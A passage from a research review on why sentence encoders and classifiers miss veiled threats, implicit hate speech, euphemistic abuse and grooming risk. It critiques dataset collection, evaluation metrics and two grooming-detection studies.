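It is unclear from these results why the gains are small. The embeddings may lack the necessary information, or the posts may contain enough telltale words to leave little room for improvement. Annotators may also have disagreed about the hard cases, and inconsistent labels would keep any encoder from getting close to 100%.

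### From frozen embeddings to fine-tuned ones

Results for frozen embeddings help explain a fine-tuned classifier's misses only if both come from the same encoder. Bihani and colleagues built their grooming classifier on Sentence-BERT, and GTE-Qwen's results on implicature don't show that Sentence-BERT's embeddings contain the same information. The Sentence-BERT encoder in Sun and colleagues' study did little better than word counts, so a classifier like the grooming one could plausibly miss indirect speech acts because its embeddings lack the information rather than because it learned a shortcut. But that result doesn't prove the information is missing, because fine-tuning can make information easier to extract, as it seems to have done for film-review sentiment.

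Sun and colleagues point out that developers usually turn a language model into an embedding model by retraining it on search or similarity data, which may not preserve everything the original model represented about implied meaning. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) shows that language models can represent much of this meaning. Probes on the internal vectors of six models detected whether a user wanted recognition or an evaluation, even when the user hadn't said so. The probes scored between 0.87 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 for word counts.

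When the probes in that study were trained on messages with a warm tone and tested on neutral ones, the score dropped to between 0.63 and 0.83. Part of what they had learned was evidently tied to the tone of the training messages. A probe for veiled threats could have the same weakness, so it needs testing on threats whose topic and tone differ from those in its training data.

### Whether embeddings should carry implied meaning

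Some researchers would not call this a fault in the embeddings. Someone searching for advice on unions usually wants passages about unions, whatever the writers' purposes, and search, recommendation and clustering may need only literal similarity. Representing implied meaning as well would make training and testing more expensive, with no clear benefit. On this view, embeddings should stay fast and general, and a large language model should handle the cases that require reasoning about context.

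Sun and colleagues accept that embeddings needn't replace language models for complex reasoning, but argue that embeddings often come first in a system and determine which texts the later parts receive. If an embedding-based filter discards a veiled threat, a language model later in the system can't recognise it.

If the filter passes on a share *r*₁ of veiled threats and the later model detects a share *r*₂ of those it receives, the whole system catches *r*₁ × *r*₂ of them. With *r*₁ = 0.3 and *r*₂ = 0.9, it catches 27%, and a perfect later model would raise this only to 30%. The operator could lower the filter's threshold to let more messages through, but if the embeddings don't separate veiled threats from compliments at all, passing on 10% of these messages will include only about 10% of the threats.

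The reply is convincing for systems that filter in this way, but it doesn't apply where a language model reads every message.

Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of the loss of accuracy that opponents worry about when they trained an encoder further on generated requests and refusals. One mix of examples raised the share of implied requests placed nearer than a refusal from 4.1% to 22.8%, but lowered accuracy at sorting ordinary requests, with ten examples of each kind, from 86.1% to 83.0%. Another mix raised the share to 20.8% and the accuracy to 87.8%. The loss therefore depends on the choice of training examples, and the developer of a threat detector can accept a larger loss than the developer of a search engine, because the detector's encoder doesn't have to be good at anything else.

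## What hate-speech classifiers catch and miss

A classifier can score well on the usual metrics even if it misses indirect messages, so its developer may not notice the problem. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 posts, 200 of them hateful. Of the hateful posts, 170 contain a cue word such as a slur and 30 don't. A classifier catches 160 of the 170 posts with a cue word and 3 of the 30 without one, and it wrongly flags 20 harmless posts.

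The classifier flagged 183 posts, 163 of them correctly, giving a precision of 0.89, a recall of 0.815 and an F1 of 0.85. However, it caught only 3 of the 30 hateful posts without a cue word, a recall of 10%. Those posts hardly affect the F1, which would still be 0.84 if the classifier had missed all 30.

If half of the 200 hateful posts instead have no cue word, and the classifier catches the same share of each kind as before, it catches 94 of the 100 posts with a cue word and 10 of the 100 without. Its F1 falls to 2 × 104/(124 + 200) = 0.64. F1 therefore depends on the mix of posts, as recall did in the earlier example of open and veiled threats, and the mix depends on the collection method.

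### How keyword sampling puts cues into the data

Few researchers collect posts at random, because most posts are harmless. One estimate puts the share of abusive tweets between 0.1% and 3%. At 1%, annotators would have to read 20,000 tweets to find 200 abusive ones. Researchers usually search for words or topics likely to turn up abuse instead, and the search terms then become cues in the dataset.

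*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) compared six datasets using the same simple text classifier, fastText. An abusive post counted as explicit if it contained a word from a list of abusive words. In the three datasets closest to a random sample, 65% to 77% of the abusive posts were explicit, and the classifier's F1 was between 83 and 88. In two datasets built around chosen topics, a smaller share of the abusive posts was explicit, 51% and 33%, and the F1 scores were lower, at 72 and 70.

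The remaining dataset, tweets collected by Waseem and Hovy, didn't fit the pattern. Only 44% of its abusive tweets were explicit, yet the F1 was 80.5. The search for tweets had brought in many sexist ones about women as football commentators, so "commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the ten words most strongly associated with abuse.

Wiegand and colleagues tested what the classifier had learned by running it on 500 new tweets containing "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive. When they removed 25 topic words from the dataset and retrained the classifier, its F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7. Two accounts had written more than 70% of the dataset's sexist tweets and one account had written 99% of the racist ones, so even without the topic words, a classifier could do well by learning those three accounts' writing styles.

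Recall reported separately for posts without abusive words can therefore still mislead a developer. A classifier trained on these tweets may catch a subtle sexist remark only because it mentions football. That cue no longer helps on data from elsewhere, where classifiers trained on these tweets score much lower.

### What researchers count as implicit

In this research, "implicit" usually means that a post contains no abusive word. This category is much wider than indirect speech acts. For example, a post that accuses an entire religious group of robbing the elderly is a direct assertion, but it counts as implicit because "rob" isn't an abusive word.

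Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021), in *Implicitly Abusive Language*, read 500 such posts from each of five datasets. On average, 15% described a group as perpetrators of crimes or other evil acts, 12% expressed other stereotypes and 9% were jokes. Calls for action, such as veiled demands for violence, made up 2.8%, and euphemisms 1.8%. Another 14.5% were explicitly abusive but used an abusive word missing from the list. A classifier could therefore do well on these data but recognise veiled threats poorly, or do poorly overall but recognise them well.

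No type could be assigned to 24% of the posts. Some were as short as "Why so", and many made sense only with a link, picture or other context that the dataset didn't include. A better encoder wouldn't help with those posts, because the information is missing from the input.

### HateCheck's separate tests

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote the test cases in *HateCheck* themselves instead of sampling them. They listed what a classifier should get right, using earlier research and interviews with 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate, and built 29 tests from the list. Eighteen contain hateful texts, such as threats or insults with altered spelling, and eleven contain harmless texts that resemble hateful ones.

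Most cases come from templates into which a program inserts the name of one of seven groups, such as women or Muslims. Five annotators checked each case, and Röttger and colleagues dropped those with unclear labels, which left 3,728. Agreement on the labels was almost perfect, with a kappa of 0.93. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.)

They fine-tuned BERT on two collections of tweets, one by Davidson and colleagues and one by Founta and colleagues. Each classifier had a macro-averaged F1 of about 70 on held-out tweets from its own collection. They also tested Perspective, Google's widely used service for scoring comments. The table gives accuracy in per cent on seven of the tests.

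| Test | Correct label | BERT, Davidson tweets | BERT, Founta tweets | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open dehumanisation of a group | Hateful | 91.4 | 80.7 | 98.6 |
| Implicit derogation of a group | Hateful | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 |
| Neutral statement that names a group | Not hateful | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 |
| Swearing without hate | Not hateful | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group itself | Not hateful | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 |
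| Negated hate | Not hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | Not hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 |

The BERT classifier trained on Davidson's tweets flagged 71% of implicit derogation, but it also flagged 79% of neutral statements that name a group, such as someone saying they live with members of that group. Naming a group was usually enough to trigger it, so the 71% is no evidence that it recognised derogation. Perspective flagged 85% of the implicit cases and only 16% of the neutral ones, so it was responding to something more than the group's name.

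Templates also let researchers change only the name of the group in a sentence. The classifier trained on Davidson's tweets labelled about 70% of the template cases correctly for six of the groups but only 35% for women. Since the sentences were otherwise identical, the difference must come from what the classifier had learned about the names.

The fourth row of the table shows that none of the three classifiers simply detected swear words. A likely reason is that both collections contain many rude tweets labelled as not hateful. These tweets are cue-only examples, with swearing but no hate, and in Lovering and colleagues' experiments such examples made a model stop relying on a cue. Röttger and colleagues expected extra training cases of negated hate, reclaimed slurs and quoted hate to help in the same way.

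These scores describe software from 2020 and are a poor guide to how current moderation systems perform. The test cases can still be used on newer systems, and *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) adapts them to ten languages. But the suite covers little of indirect speech, with only one of its eighteen tests of hateful content about implicit derogation. Röttger and colleagues left out humour because people disagree about when it is hateful, and for practical reasons they left out anything that depends on context beyond a single text. They also warn that passing a test shows only that a classifier lacks one specific weakness.

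### The implicit hate corpus

ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Hatred*, collected real posts instead. They started with 4.7 million tweets from the accounts of American hate groups, kept those containing words typical of each group's ideology, and removed tweets that an existing classifier or a list of slurs and swear words marked as explicit. Only 3.2% of the hateful posts in the final corpus contain swearing, compared with about 70% in Davidson's collection and 74% in Founta's.

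Three crowdworkers labelled each tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or neither. Trained annotators then sorted the implicit tweets into six types, such as stereotypes, irony and threats. Others wrote an implied statement for each one, which states explicitly what the tweet conveys.

A linear classifier using only which words occurred reached an F1 of 64.4 at separating implicit hate from harmless tweets. A fine-tuned BERT reached 68.9, or 70.4 with extra training examples made by translating tweets into Russian and back. Perspective, untrained on the corpus, reached 55.2. Words alone therefore brought the linear classifier within 4.5 points of the fine-tuned BERT without the extra examples, even after the removal of slurs and swear words. Newer encoders have improved on this only moderately, judging by their small gains over word counts in Sun and colleagues' 2026 tests on indirect hate.

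The best BERT classifier missed only 5.5% of the threatening tweets, but it missed 36.3% of those classed as incitement, which mostly praise the writer's own group or a hateful ideology. The low miss rate for threats is weaker evidence that the classifier can detect veiled threats than it seems, because of where the threatening tweets came from.

The first round of labelling had found only 57 of them. To get more, ElSherief and colleagues used a BERT classifier to find likely candidates in unlabelled tweets and added posts from two other datasets, which raised the number to 666. They did the same for irony and for claims that a group is inferior. These three types had the lowest miss rates, between 5.5% and 12.3%, while the three that had hardly grown had miss rates of 23% to 36%.

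A BERT classifier probably finds tweets more easily if another BERT classifier found them first, and posts from a different source may differ in style from the rest of the corpus. ElSherief and colleagues mention both risks. The low miss rate for threats may therefore be due more to how they found the tweets than to BERT's ability to recognise a threat.

They also read 100 hateful tweets that the classifier had missed. About 15% contained coded symbols, which a glossary could resolve. In 25%, the hate depended on how the tweet framed a group, as when someone shares a true headline about the religion of three convicted men. A news agency could post the same headline without hatred, so a classifier that sees only the words has the same limit described earlier for "I know where you live". Another 15% were ironic, and 11% required common knowledge about social norms.

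### Making the harmless sentences harder

A classifier learns to separate hateful training texts from harmless ones, so the choice of harmless texts matters as much as the choice of hateful ones. Wiegand, Kampfmeier and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Euphemistic Abuse*. They asked crowdworkers to paraphrase 97 blunt insults, such as "You are boring", without using any abusive words. One worker wrote that the person made watching paint dry something to look forward to.

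To make the harmless sentences, they cut each paraphrase down to a fragment that was no longer abusive, and other workers completed it in a harmless way. Most completions still had to be negative in tone, so that tone alone wouldn't reveal which sentences were abusive. Five people judged every sentence. The final set has 640 abusive and 1,157 harmless sentences of about the same length.

RoBERTa, fine-tuned on this set and tested on paraphrases of insults it hadn't seen, reached an F1 of 64.5. A classifier that always chose the larger class would get 39.2, and a single human annotator got 78.3. RoBERTa's F1 rose to 95.7 when the abusive sentences stayed the same but ordinary harmless tweets replaced the carefully written harmless sentences in both training and testing. A score in the nineties on indirect abuse can therefore result simply from taking the harmless texts from a different source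 than the abusive ones.

The sentences contained the information needed for a better score. A simple classifier reached 75.6 using six features marked by hand, such as whether the sentence gives someone a bizarre habit or pairs a positive word with a negative one. Missing context therefore can't be the explanation for most of these sentences. The experiment doesn't show whether RoBERTa's embeddings lacked the information or its classifier failed to use it, and fewer than 1,800 sentences may have been too few to learn from.

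Wiegand and Ruppenhofer (2024), in *Oddballs and Misfits*, studied abuse that presents a group as abnormal without saying anything openly negative. A mild example is the claim that members of some group sprinkle flour on their gardens for luck. Crowdworkers invented such sentences about an unnamed "they", and one of the researchers wrote a normal counterpart for each. The researchers then replaced "they" with each of seven groups, and members of that group judged whether the sentence was abusive. In about 86% of cases, the members judged the norm-breaking sentences abusive and the normal ones not abusive.

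They also removed accidental cues such as "rarely", which often appeared in the normal counterparts because adding it is an easy way to turn odd behaviour into normal behaviour. The table shows the F1 for telling odd behaviour from normal, with three sets of normal sentences.

| Normal sentences | Word counts | BERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4 | 80.4 | 81.7 | 88.2 |
| Written by a researcher, cues left in | 67.3 | 77.1 | 87.0 |
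| Written by a researcher, cues removed | 48.8 | 68.7 | 83.4 |

BERT barely beats word counts on the easiest version, but on the hardest version it is 20 points ahead, and word counts do no better than guessing. This suggests BERT had learned something about what is normal that its score on the easy version did not show. DeBERTa, a larger and later encoder, lost only five points between the two versions, so it depended much less on the cues.

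Existing abuse detectors did badly on the sentences that named a group, with average F1 scores between 57 and 63. DeBERTa trained only on the "they" sentences averaged 73.7, GPT-4 without any training examples 76.2, and a human annotator 82.5. GPT-4 had trouble with true statements about unusual practices, such as that Muslims pray at dawn. It correctly classified only 58% of 85 such sentences from Twitter, compared with 89% for a person. It seems to have treated "uncommon in Western society" as a sign of abuse. The prompt encouraged this because its only question was whether the behaviour was common there.

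### False alarms on quoted and recounted hate

A classifier that relies on hateful wording also flags people who repeat it for another reason. Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who calls a group greedy is using the stereotype, while someone who replies that the charge comes from medieval prejudice is only mentioning it.

*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tests classifiers on hateful statements paired with experts' replies to them. The replies often repeat several words of the original, so they naturally contain the surface cues of hate speech without being hateful.

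| Classifier | Hateful statements flagged | Replies wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT trained on ToxiGen | 22% | 24% |
| Perspective, "identity attack" score | 67% | 21% |
| RoBERTa trained on hate speech | 73% | 18% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78% | 11% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 9% |

The figures have margins of error of roughly 5 to 10 points. HateBERT, a version of BERT further trained on abusive text, flagged replies about as often as the hateful statements they answered, so its flags didn't distinguish the two. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12% of the replies defending Jewish people but fewer than 1% of those defending migrants.

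GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are now old models, but one result still helps explain their errors. Gligorić and colleagues changed the prompt to explain the difference between use and mention, give examples and ask for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4's false alarms on replies to hate fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%. The text and weights were the same, so GPT-4 already had most of the ability it needed, but the original prompt didn't elicit it. A fine-tuned sentence-embedding classifier has no prompt to change, so its developer would have to add training examples instead.

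People who describe their own experience of racism face the same problem, because their posts repeat what someone said to them. For *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media*, Gunturi, Kumar and colleagues (2024) collected 2,000 posts that were subtle acts of racism against Black people and 1,264 that recounted such acts. Their best fine-tuned language model distinguished the two with 95.4% accuracy.

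That is encouraging, but keyword sampling may explain much of it. The researchers searched for phrases such as "As a black woman" and "I'm a black man" to find the recounted experiences, and phrases such as "black people" to find the acts. Most of the posts came from Reddit, where only four forums supplied both kinds. A classifier could do well by checking for a first-person phrase or a forum's usual topics. Testing it on first-person posts that commit such an act would show whether it had learned more than these cues.

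### How much annotator disagreement explains

Even a perfect classifier would seem to make mistakes if annotators disagreed about which posts are hateful, so low scores on implicit hate may not be the classifier's fault. In the implicit hate corpus, all three crowdworkers gave the same label to only 45.6% of the tweets. Trained annotators then reviewed the 4,909 tweets that the crowd had labelled as implicit hate, which left 4,153, a reduction of 15%.

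The trained annotators checked only the tweets that the crowd had called implicit hate. Any implicit hate among the 13,291 tweets labelled harmless stayed there, and a classifier that correctly flagged it would be marked wrong. A rough calculation shows how far this could lower the score. Suppose a perfect classifier flags all 6,346 implicit tweets in the expanded corpus and also *h* hateful tweets that the crowd had labelled harmless. Its measured F1 would be

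2 × 6,346 / (2 × 6,346 + *h*).

A perfect classifier's score would fall to 0.704, the best BERT score, only if about 5,300 of the tweets labelled harmless, or 40%, were mislabelled. Errors on that scale seem unlikely. If 5% were mislabelled, the perfect classifier would still score 0.95. This calculation leaves out mistaken labels in the training data, which can do further damage by teaching the classifier the wrong thing.

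The human scores in the two crowdsourced datasets give another estimate of how much annotator disagreement matters. One annotator's judgments had an F1 of 78.3 on euphemistic abuse and 82.5 on abuse that presents a group as abnormal. Disagreement could account for most of the distance between those scores and 100. It could not account for the further 14 points by which RoBERTa trailed the annotator on euphemisms, or the 20 points or more by which existing detectors trailed on the other set. The true gap between people and classifiers is somewhat smaller, because the annotator's own vote was one of the five that decided the correct label, which makes the human scores a little too high.

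Annotator disagreement explains even less of HateCheck's results. Its annotators almost always agreed, yet BERT wrongly flagged 87% of the negated statements as hateful. But the evidence that classifiers miss indirect hate comes mostly from datasets where annotators disagree more.

Some annotators also know more than others, so not every disagreement is noise. Gunturi and colleagues asked six Black and nine non-Black participants to label posts. One post asked why Black people are so good at sports. All six Black participants recognised it as a microaggression, while two of the others took it as praise. They used the Black participants' labels to settle such cases. A majority vote among people who don't recognise the stereotype would have labelled the post harmless, and a classifier trained on that label would learn to miss it.

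Whose view counts can also matter for sarcasm. *Killing me softly* (Frenda, Patti and Rosso, 2022) cites research in which the people who made sarcastic remarks found them funny but the targets didn't. If a dataset keeps each annotator's label and some information about the annotator, a developer can check whether a classifier fails on posts that all annotators label as hateful or mainly on posts they disagree about.

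## What the grooming-detection studies found

Grooming is harder to study than hate speech because chats between offenders and children are difficult to obtain and distressing to read. Two Purdue University studies from February 2025 used some of these chats to test how well sentence encoders could predict risk. In the regression study, Bihani and colleagues trained Sentence-BERT to predict a numerical risk score. In the classification study, *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification*, Bihani and Rayz (2025) trained three encoders to assign one of three risk levels. Both papers attribute the models' errors on high-risk passages to indirect language.

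### The chats and the people who rated them

Both studies took their human ratings from Ringenberg's doctoral thesis, *The DVL in the Details*, which compared the chats that offenders had with decoys, victims and law enforcement officers. Decoys are adult volunteers who pose as children online to collect evidence against offenders. The officers also posed as children. The victims were real children.

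The chats appear to be the 60 that *Implications of Using Internet Sting Corpora to Approximate Underage Victims* (Ringenberg, Seigfried-Spellar and Rayz, 2021) describes, with 20 from each group. The decoy chats total 28,505 lines, the victim chats 10,469 and the police chats 5,140. The police chats are shorter partly because officers often stopped once they had enough evidence or moved to another app.

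For each line, an annotator decided whether a given grooming strategy was fully present, partly present or absent. "Partly present" covered passing references and lines that led to a strategy or followed from it. An expert and an undergraduate both rated six chats and agreed on more than 80% of their annotations. The expert then rated 51 chats alone.

The 80% figure covers only the "fully present" ratings. Ringenberg and colleagues introduced the partial ratings to help the annotators discuss difficult lines, and warned that anyone who analysed them would first need to measure agreement on them. Both Purdue studies include the partial ratings in their risk scores, but neither reports measuring that agreement. Some of the models' errors could therefore be disagreements with one person's borderline judgments.

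### From ratings to three risk levels

A passage's risk score, *n*, is the sum of its ratings for the twelve strategies, with partial presence counting half. A passage is a window of three consecutive messages in the regression study and four in the classification study. The score could reach 12, but Bihani and Rayz never found more than five strategies together. Every strategy counts equally, so a passage with three mild strategies scores higher than one with a single grave strategy.

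Both studies then sort the scores into moderate, significant and severe risk with fuzzy sets, which allow a passage to belong partly to several levels at once. Membership depends on the bell curve

φ(*z*) = e^(−*z*²/2) / √(2π),

and the three levels use it as follows:

| Level | Membership of a passage with score *n* | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | φ(*n* − 0.2)^0.2 | 0.83 |
| Significant | φ(*n* − 1) | 0.40 |
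| Severe | φ(*n* − 2)² | 0.16 |

A passage gets the highest level in which its membership exceeds 0.5.

The rule as printed can't have produced the published results. Membership in the significant and severe levels never reaches 0.5, so no passage could belong to either. Rescaling the curves so that each peaks at 1 doesn't fix the rule. A passage with no grooming strategies would then have a membership of 0.61 in the significant level, and the moderate level would be empty. Passages that score 3 or more wouldn't belong to any level, because each curve falls on both sides of its peak.

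The researchers must have used some other rule in practice. It probably put high scores in the severe level, but the boundaries between the levels are unknown, so it is hard to say how serious a "severe" passage is or to repeat the studies on other chats.

### The results

The regression study trained and tested a separate model for each group of chats. The mean squared error rose sharply at the top level.

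| Risk level | Police | Victims | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1.88 | 1.28 | 1.19 |
| Significant | 1.21 | 1.36 | 1.75 |
| Severe | 6.59 | 9.10 | 7.76 |
| Overall | 3.55 | 3.43 | 3.22 |

An error of 9.10 means that predictions typically miss by about three points, since 3² = 9. The model for victim chats has an overall error between those of the police and decoy models. Bihani and colleagues conclude that it performs worse than the other two, which is true of severe passages.

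The classification study also trained a separate model for each group. It compared Sentence-BERT with sentence encoders built on RoBERTa and MPNet. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the three encoders.

| Risk level | Police | Victims | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.83–0.84 | 0.89–0.90 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Significant | 0.46–0.49 | 0.39–0.43 | 0.26–0.27 |
| Severe | 0.53–0.82 | 0.68–0.74 | 0.67–0.71 |
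| Average | 0.70–0.71 | 0.67–0.68 | 0.59–0.60 |

The severe F1 of 0.53 for Sentence-BERT on police chats is probably a misprint. The three scores printed for that encoder on those chats are 0.83, 0.47 and 0.53, which average 0.61, but the paper prints an average of 0.70. The other eight averages in the table are correct to within rounding. A severe score of about 0.80 would give the printed average, and the other two encoders scored 0.80 and 0.82 on the same passages. Without that score, severe F1 ranges from 0.67 to 0.82.

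Small differences between these scores mean little, because each group has only 20 chats and neither study gives margins of error. Neither reports how it divided the data into training and test sets, which matters because neighbouring windows can share most of their messages. If the researchers split the windows at random, the training set contained parts of many test passages.

### The explanation and the evidence for it

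Bihani and colleagues read the severe passages that their model had misjudged and found that many contained nothing explicit. They attributed the errors to surface associations. Bihani and Rayz gave the same explanation for their classifiers' errors and added coded language as another cause.

Both studies cite *Learning Shortcuts* (Bihani and Rayz, 2024) for the general claim about shortcuts. This survey covers work on tasks such as sentence-pair inference and fact checking. It draws on experiments like those of Du and colleagues and includes no grooming data. The idea that grooming classifiers learn shortcuts is therefore based on inference from other tasks and a reading of the errors.

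Testing whether indirectness causes the model's errors requires comparing the severe passages it misjudged with those it judged correctly. If 70 out of 100 passages in each group contain nothing explicit, the model does equally well on explicit and inexplicit passages, and indirectness doesn't explain its errors. If the figure is 70 out of 100 for the misjudged passages but only 20 out of 100 for the correctly judged ones, indirectness is a much more plausible explanation. The published results don't allow this comparison, because nobody labelled the passages as direct or indirect.

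Even a clear difference between results on direct and indirect passages might not be due to indirectness, since the indirect passages may also be shorter or come from a few unusual chats. An experiment would have to vary the indirectness itself, for example by having experts write direct and indirect versions of the same message.

There is also no lexical baseline. If one performed as well as Sentence-BERT, that would support the suspicion that the encoder contributed little beyond the words themselves. If Sentence-BERT did much better, it would have to be using more than words, and "surface associations" would be at best an incomplete description of what it learned.

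A different explanation is that the models didn't have enough context. The annotators read whole chats, while the models saw only three or four messages. Judging by the classification study's figures on unknown words, four messages contain only about 18 to 24 words. Ringenberg and colleagues observed that many lines would look innocuous out of context, and a partial rating can depend on a line outside the window. The models may have failed to recognize some passages as severe because anyone who saw only those words would find them harmless.

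A second annotator could test this by rating the same short windows without seeing the rest of the chat. If the annotator also gave the severe passages low scores, the problem would be the input.

### Why squared error is largest at the top of the scale

The pattern in the regression study can arise even if a model ignores the text. Take 100 passages, of which 50 score 0, 25 score 1 and 25 score 4. Their mean score is 1.25. A program that always predicts 1.25 has these squared errors:

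| Risk level | True score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 1.6 |
| Significant | 1 | 0.1 |
| Severe | 4 | 7.6 |
| Overall | | 2.7 |

The numbers are invented, but the jump at the top is much like the one Bihani and colleagues found. It appears because the severe scores are furthest from the mean and squaring magnifies large distances.

Their model did better than this. Its predictions distinguished moderate from severe passages, though they hardly distinguished moderate from significant ones. The study doesn't compare the model with a constant prediction, so it's unclear how much the model had learned. That comparison would be easy, because the squared error from always predicting the mean is the variance of the scores. In the invented example, that error is lower than the overall error of any of the three trained models, but in the real data it may well be higher.

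A model that has learned something still underestimates high scores. Training on squared error rewards it for predicting, for each text, the average score of passages that look the same to it. If the model can account for a share *R*² of the variation in the scores, passages with a true score *y* get an average prediction of roughly

*m* + *R*²(*y* − *m*),

where *m* is the mean score. With a mean of 1.25 and an *R*² of 0.4, passages that score 4 get an average prediction of 1.25 + 0.4 × 2.75 = 2.35. Passages that score 0 get 0.75, which is too high, but by less than half as much. Anything that makes the scores hard to predict has this effect, whether it is indirect wording, missing context or inconsistent rating.

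The problem is usually worst when high scores are rare, because the mean is then close to the low scores. But severe passages don't seem to have been rare here. If the overall errors pool all the passages, the errors at each level imply that severe passages make up 24% to 44% of the data, depending on the group. So a shortage of severe examples doesn't convincingly explain the errors, though distance from the mean still does.

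### The middle level is the hardest

F1 depends only on whether the predicted level is right, so distance from the mean doesn't inflate it. By this measure, all three encoders did worst on significant risk rather than severe risk in all three groups. The probable misprint doesn't change this order. If indirect language in the most dangerous passages were the main difficulty, severe passages should have had the lowest scores.

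A middle level is hard to classify, regardless of indirectness, because a slight misjudgment in either direction gives the wrong answer. The moderate and severe levels each have a neighbour on only one side. Unclear boundaries and uncertain half-point ratings make these errors more likely.

A level's F1 also depends on how common the level is. Assigning levels at random, in their true proportions, would give an F1 of about 0.60 on a level with 60% of the passages and 0.15 on a level with 15%. The moderate level's lead may partly reflect how common it is. Without the proportions, the F1 scores can't show which level the encoders recognized best from the text.

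The scores for severe passages show that the encoders picked up something useful from very short passages. The scores can also fit the explanation that Bihani and Rayz prefer, because their classifiers put some severe passages in the lowest level, a larger error than confusing two adjacent levels. Nobody has checked whether those passages were more indirect than the ones the classifiers got right.

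### Unknown words

Bihani and Rayz also argue that misspellings, abbreviations and emojis cause errors because they produce words outside the encoder's vocabulary. This would be a problem with disguised wording, not indirect speech acts. Their figures by group only partly support the argument.

| Chats with | Unknown words | Unknown words per window | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 26.7% | 4.85 | 0.70–0.71 |
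| Victims | 20.7% | 4.88 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Decoys | 30.8% | 6.48 | 0.59–0.60 |

Decoy chats have the most unknown words and the lowest scores, which is consistent with the argument. But police chats have a larger share of unknown words than victim chats, and the classifiers did slightly better on them. Excluding the misprinted score, they did clearly better on severe passages from police chats, scoring 0.80 to 0.82, compared with 0.68 to 0.74 on those from victim chats.

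Three groups are too few to settle the question, especially as they differ in many other ways. Comparing passages within a group would be more useful. The argument would be much stronger if misjudged passages contained more unknown words than correctly judged ones, and if correcting the spelling reduced the errors. Calling the words "unknown" may also overstate the difficulty, since the tokenizer breaks an unfamiliar word into familiar pieces, and fine-tuning can teach an encoder what a common abbreviation means.

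### Decoys and real children

Most grooming research uses decoy chats because an organisation called Perverted Justice published about 600 of them after the offenders' convictions. Researchers disagree about whether a detector trained on these chats would work on chats with real children.

Ringenberg gives reasons to expect decoys and officers to behave differently from real victims. Decoys and officers may not initiate contact, suggest a meeting or begin a sexual conversation. They also want evidence, so they may respond positively where a child would feel uncomfortable. When Ringenberg and colleagues compared the 60 chats, they found that decoys and officers repeatedly asked offenders to explain vague remarks and euphemisms. They did not see real victims do this.

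The questions draw out intentions that might otherwise stay implicit, which matters for a classifier that relies on surface cues. For example, an acknowledgement of the age difference occurred in 95% of the decoy chats and 90% of the police chats but only 35% of the victim chats, probably because many victims already knew the offender. A detector trained on stings could learn to depend on such statements even though most victim chats lack them.

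The number of chats containing a tactic differed significantly between the groups for six of the 14 tactics compared. With 20 chats per group, only large differences would be statistically significant, so the other eight tactics may also differ.

Schneevogt, Chiang and Grant (2018), in *Do Perverted Justice chat logs contain examples of Overt Persuasion*, looked for two forceful kinds of behaviour that earlier research had found in one offender's chats with real children. They found that one was rare and the other absent in 622 decoy chats, and concluded that decoy data don't truly represent conversations with victims. However, they compared this large set of decoy chats with only one offender's chats with victims.

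However, *A corpus-assisted discourse analysis of children's and groomers' talk* (Evans and Lorenzo-Dus, 2025) reports that offenders' main tactics occurred with very similar relative frequency in the entire Perverted Justice collection and in chats with real children, obtained from British police. According to that paper, *Online Child Sexual Grooming Discourse* (Lorenzo-Dus, Evans and Mullineux-Morgan, 2023) made the comparison by applying one labelling scheme to the offenders' messages in both datasets.

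These findings may be compatible, because the similarity is in what offenders do and much of the difference is in how the other person replies. Virginia Tech's *PJ vs IGDD Datasets*, a summary of a study still in preparation, compares the decoys with real teenagers who donated their Instagram messages. It reports that the decoys' language differed greatly from the teenagers' but was very similar to that of the offenders they were talking to. A classifier that reads both sides of a chat could learn the decoy's style as a cue, even if the offender behaves just as he would with a child.

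If victim chats are less explicit, models that depend on explicit wording should perform worse on them. The Purdue results are mixed. Victim chats had the largest squared error on severe passages, but compared with decoy chats, their F1 on those passages was about the same and their average F1 was higher. Neither study tested a decoy-trained model on victim chats, although the researchers had the data to do so. This would be the most direct test of whether decoys are an adequate substitute.

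### Newer detectors and what their scores measure

Recent detectors get very high scores on decoy data. *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone* (2025) fine-tuned a small, one-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama language model to identify offenders in PAN12, a dataset from a 2012 contest. The model's F1 was 0.99, and two earlier approaches had reached 0.98.

The offenders' chats in PAN12 come from Perverted Justice, while the other chats come from elsewhere, including a website where adult strangers chatted with each other. As with the euphemistic insults, a classifier may therefore be partly learning to recognise the source. The chats are also labelled by source, so some from the strangers' website may contain grooming but be labelled harmless. A detector that correctly flagged those chats would lose points.

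Simple word lists did well on these data from the start. Lykousas and Patsakis (2020), in *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks*, note that the best entry in the contest's task on individual messages used a dictionary of terms associated with the stages of grooming. By contrast, Evans and Lorenzo-Dus, who studied 75 chats with real children, stress that recognising grooming takes more than spotting telltale words. Offenders and children often wrote alike, perhaps because offenders try to make their differences less obvious.

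An, Ryu and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*. Their detector reads a chat one message at a time and has to raise an alert at a message that annotators rated as risky. An alert at a harmless message in a grooming chat doesn't count as a success. The test set had 69 grooming chats, again with decoys, and 11,733 other chats.

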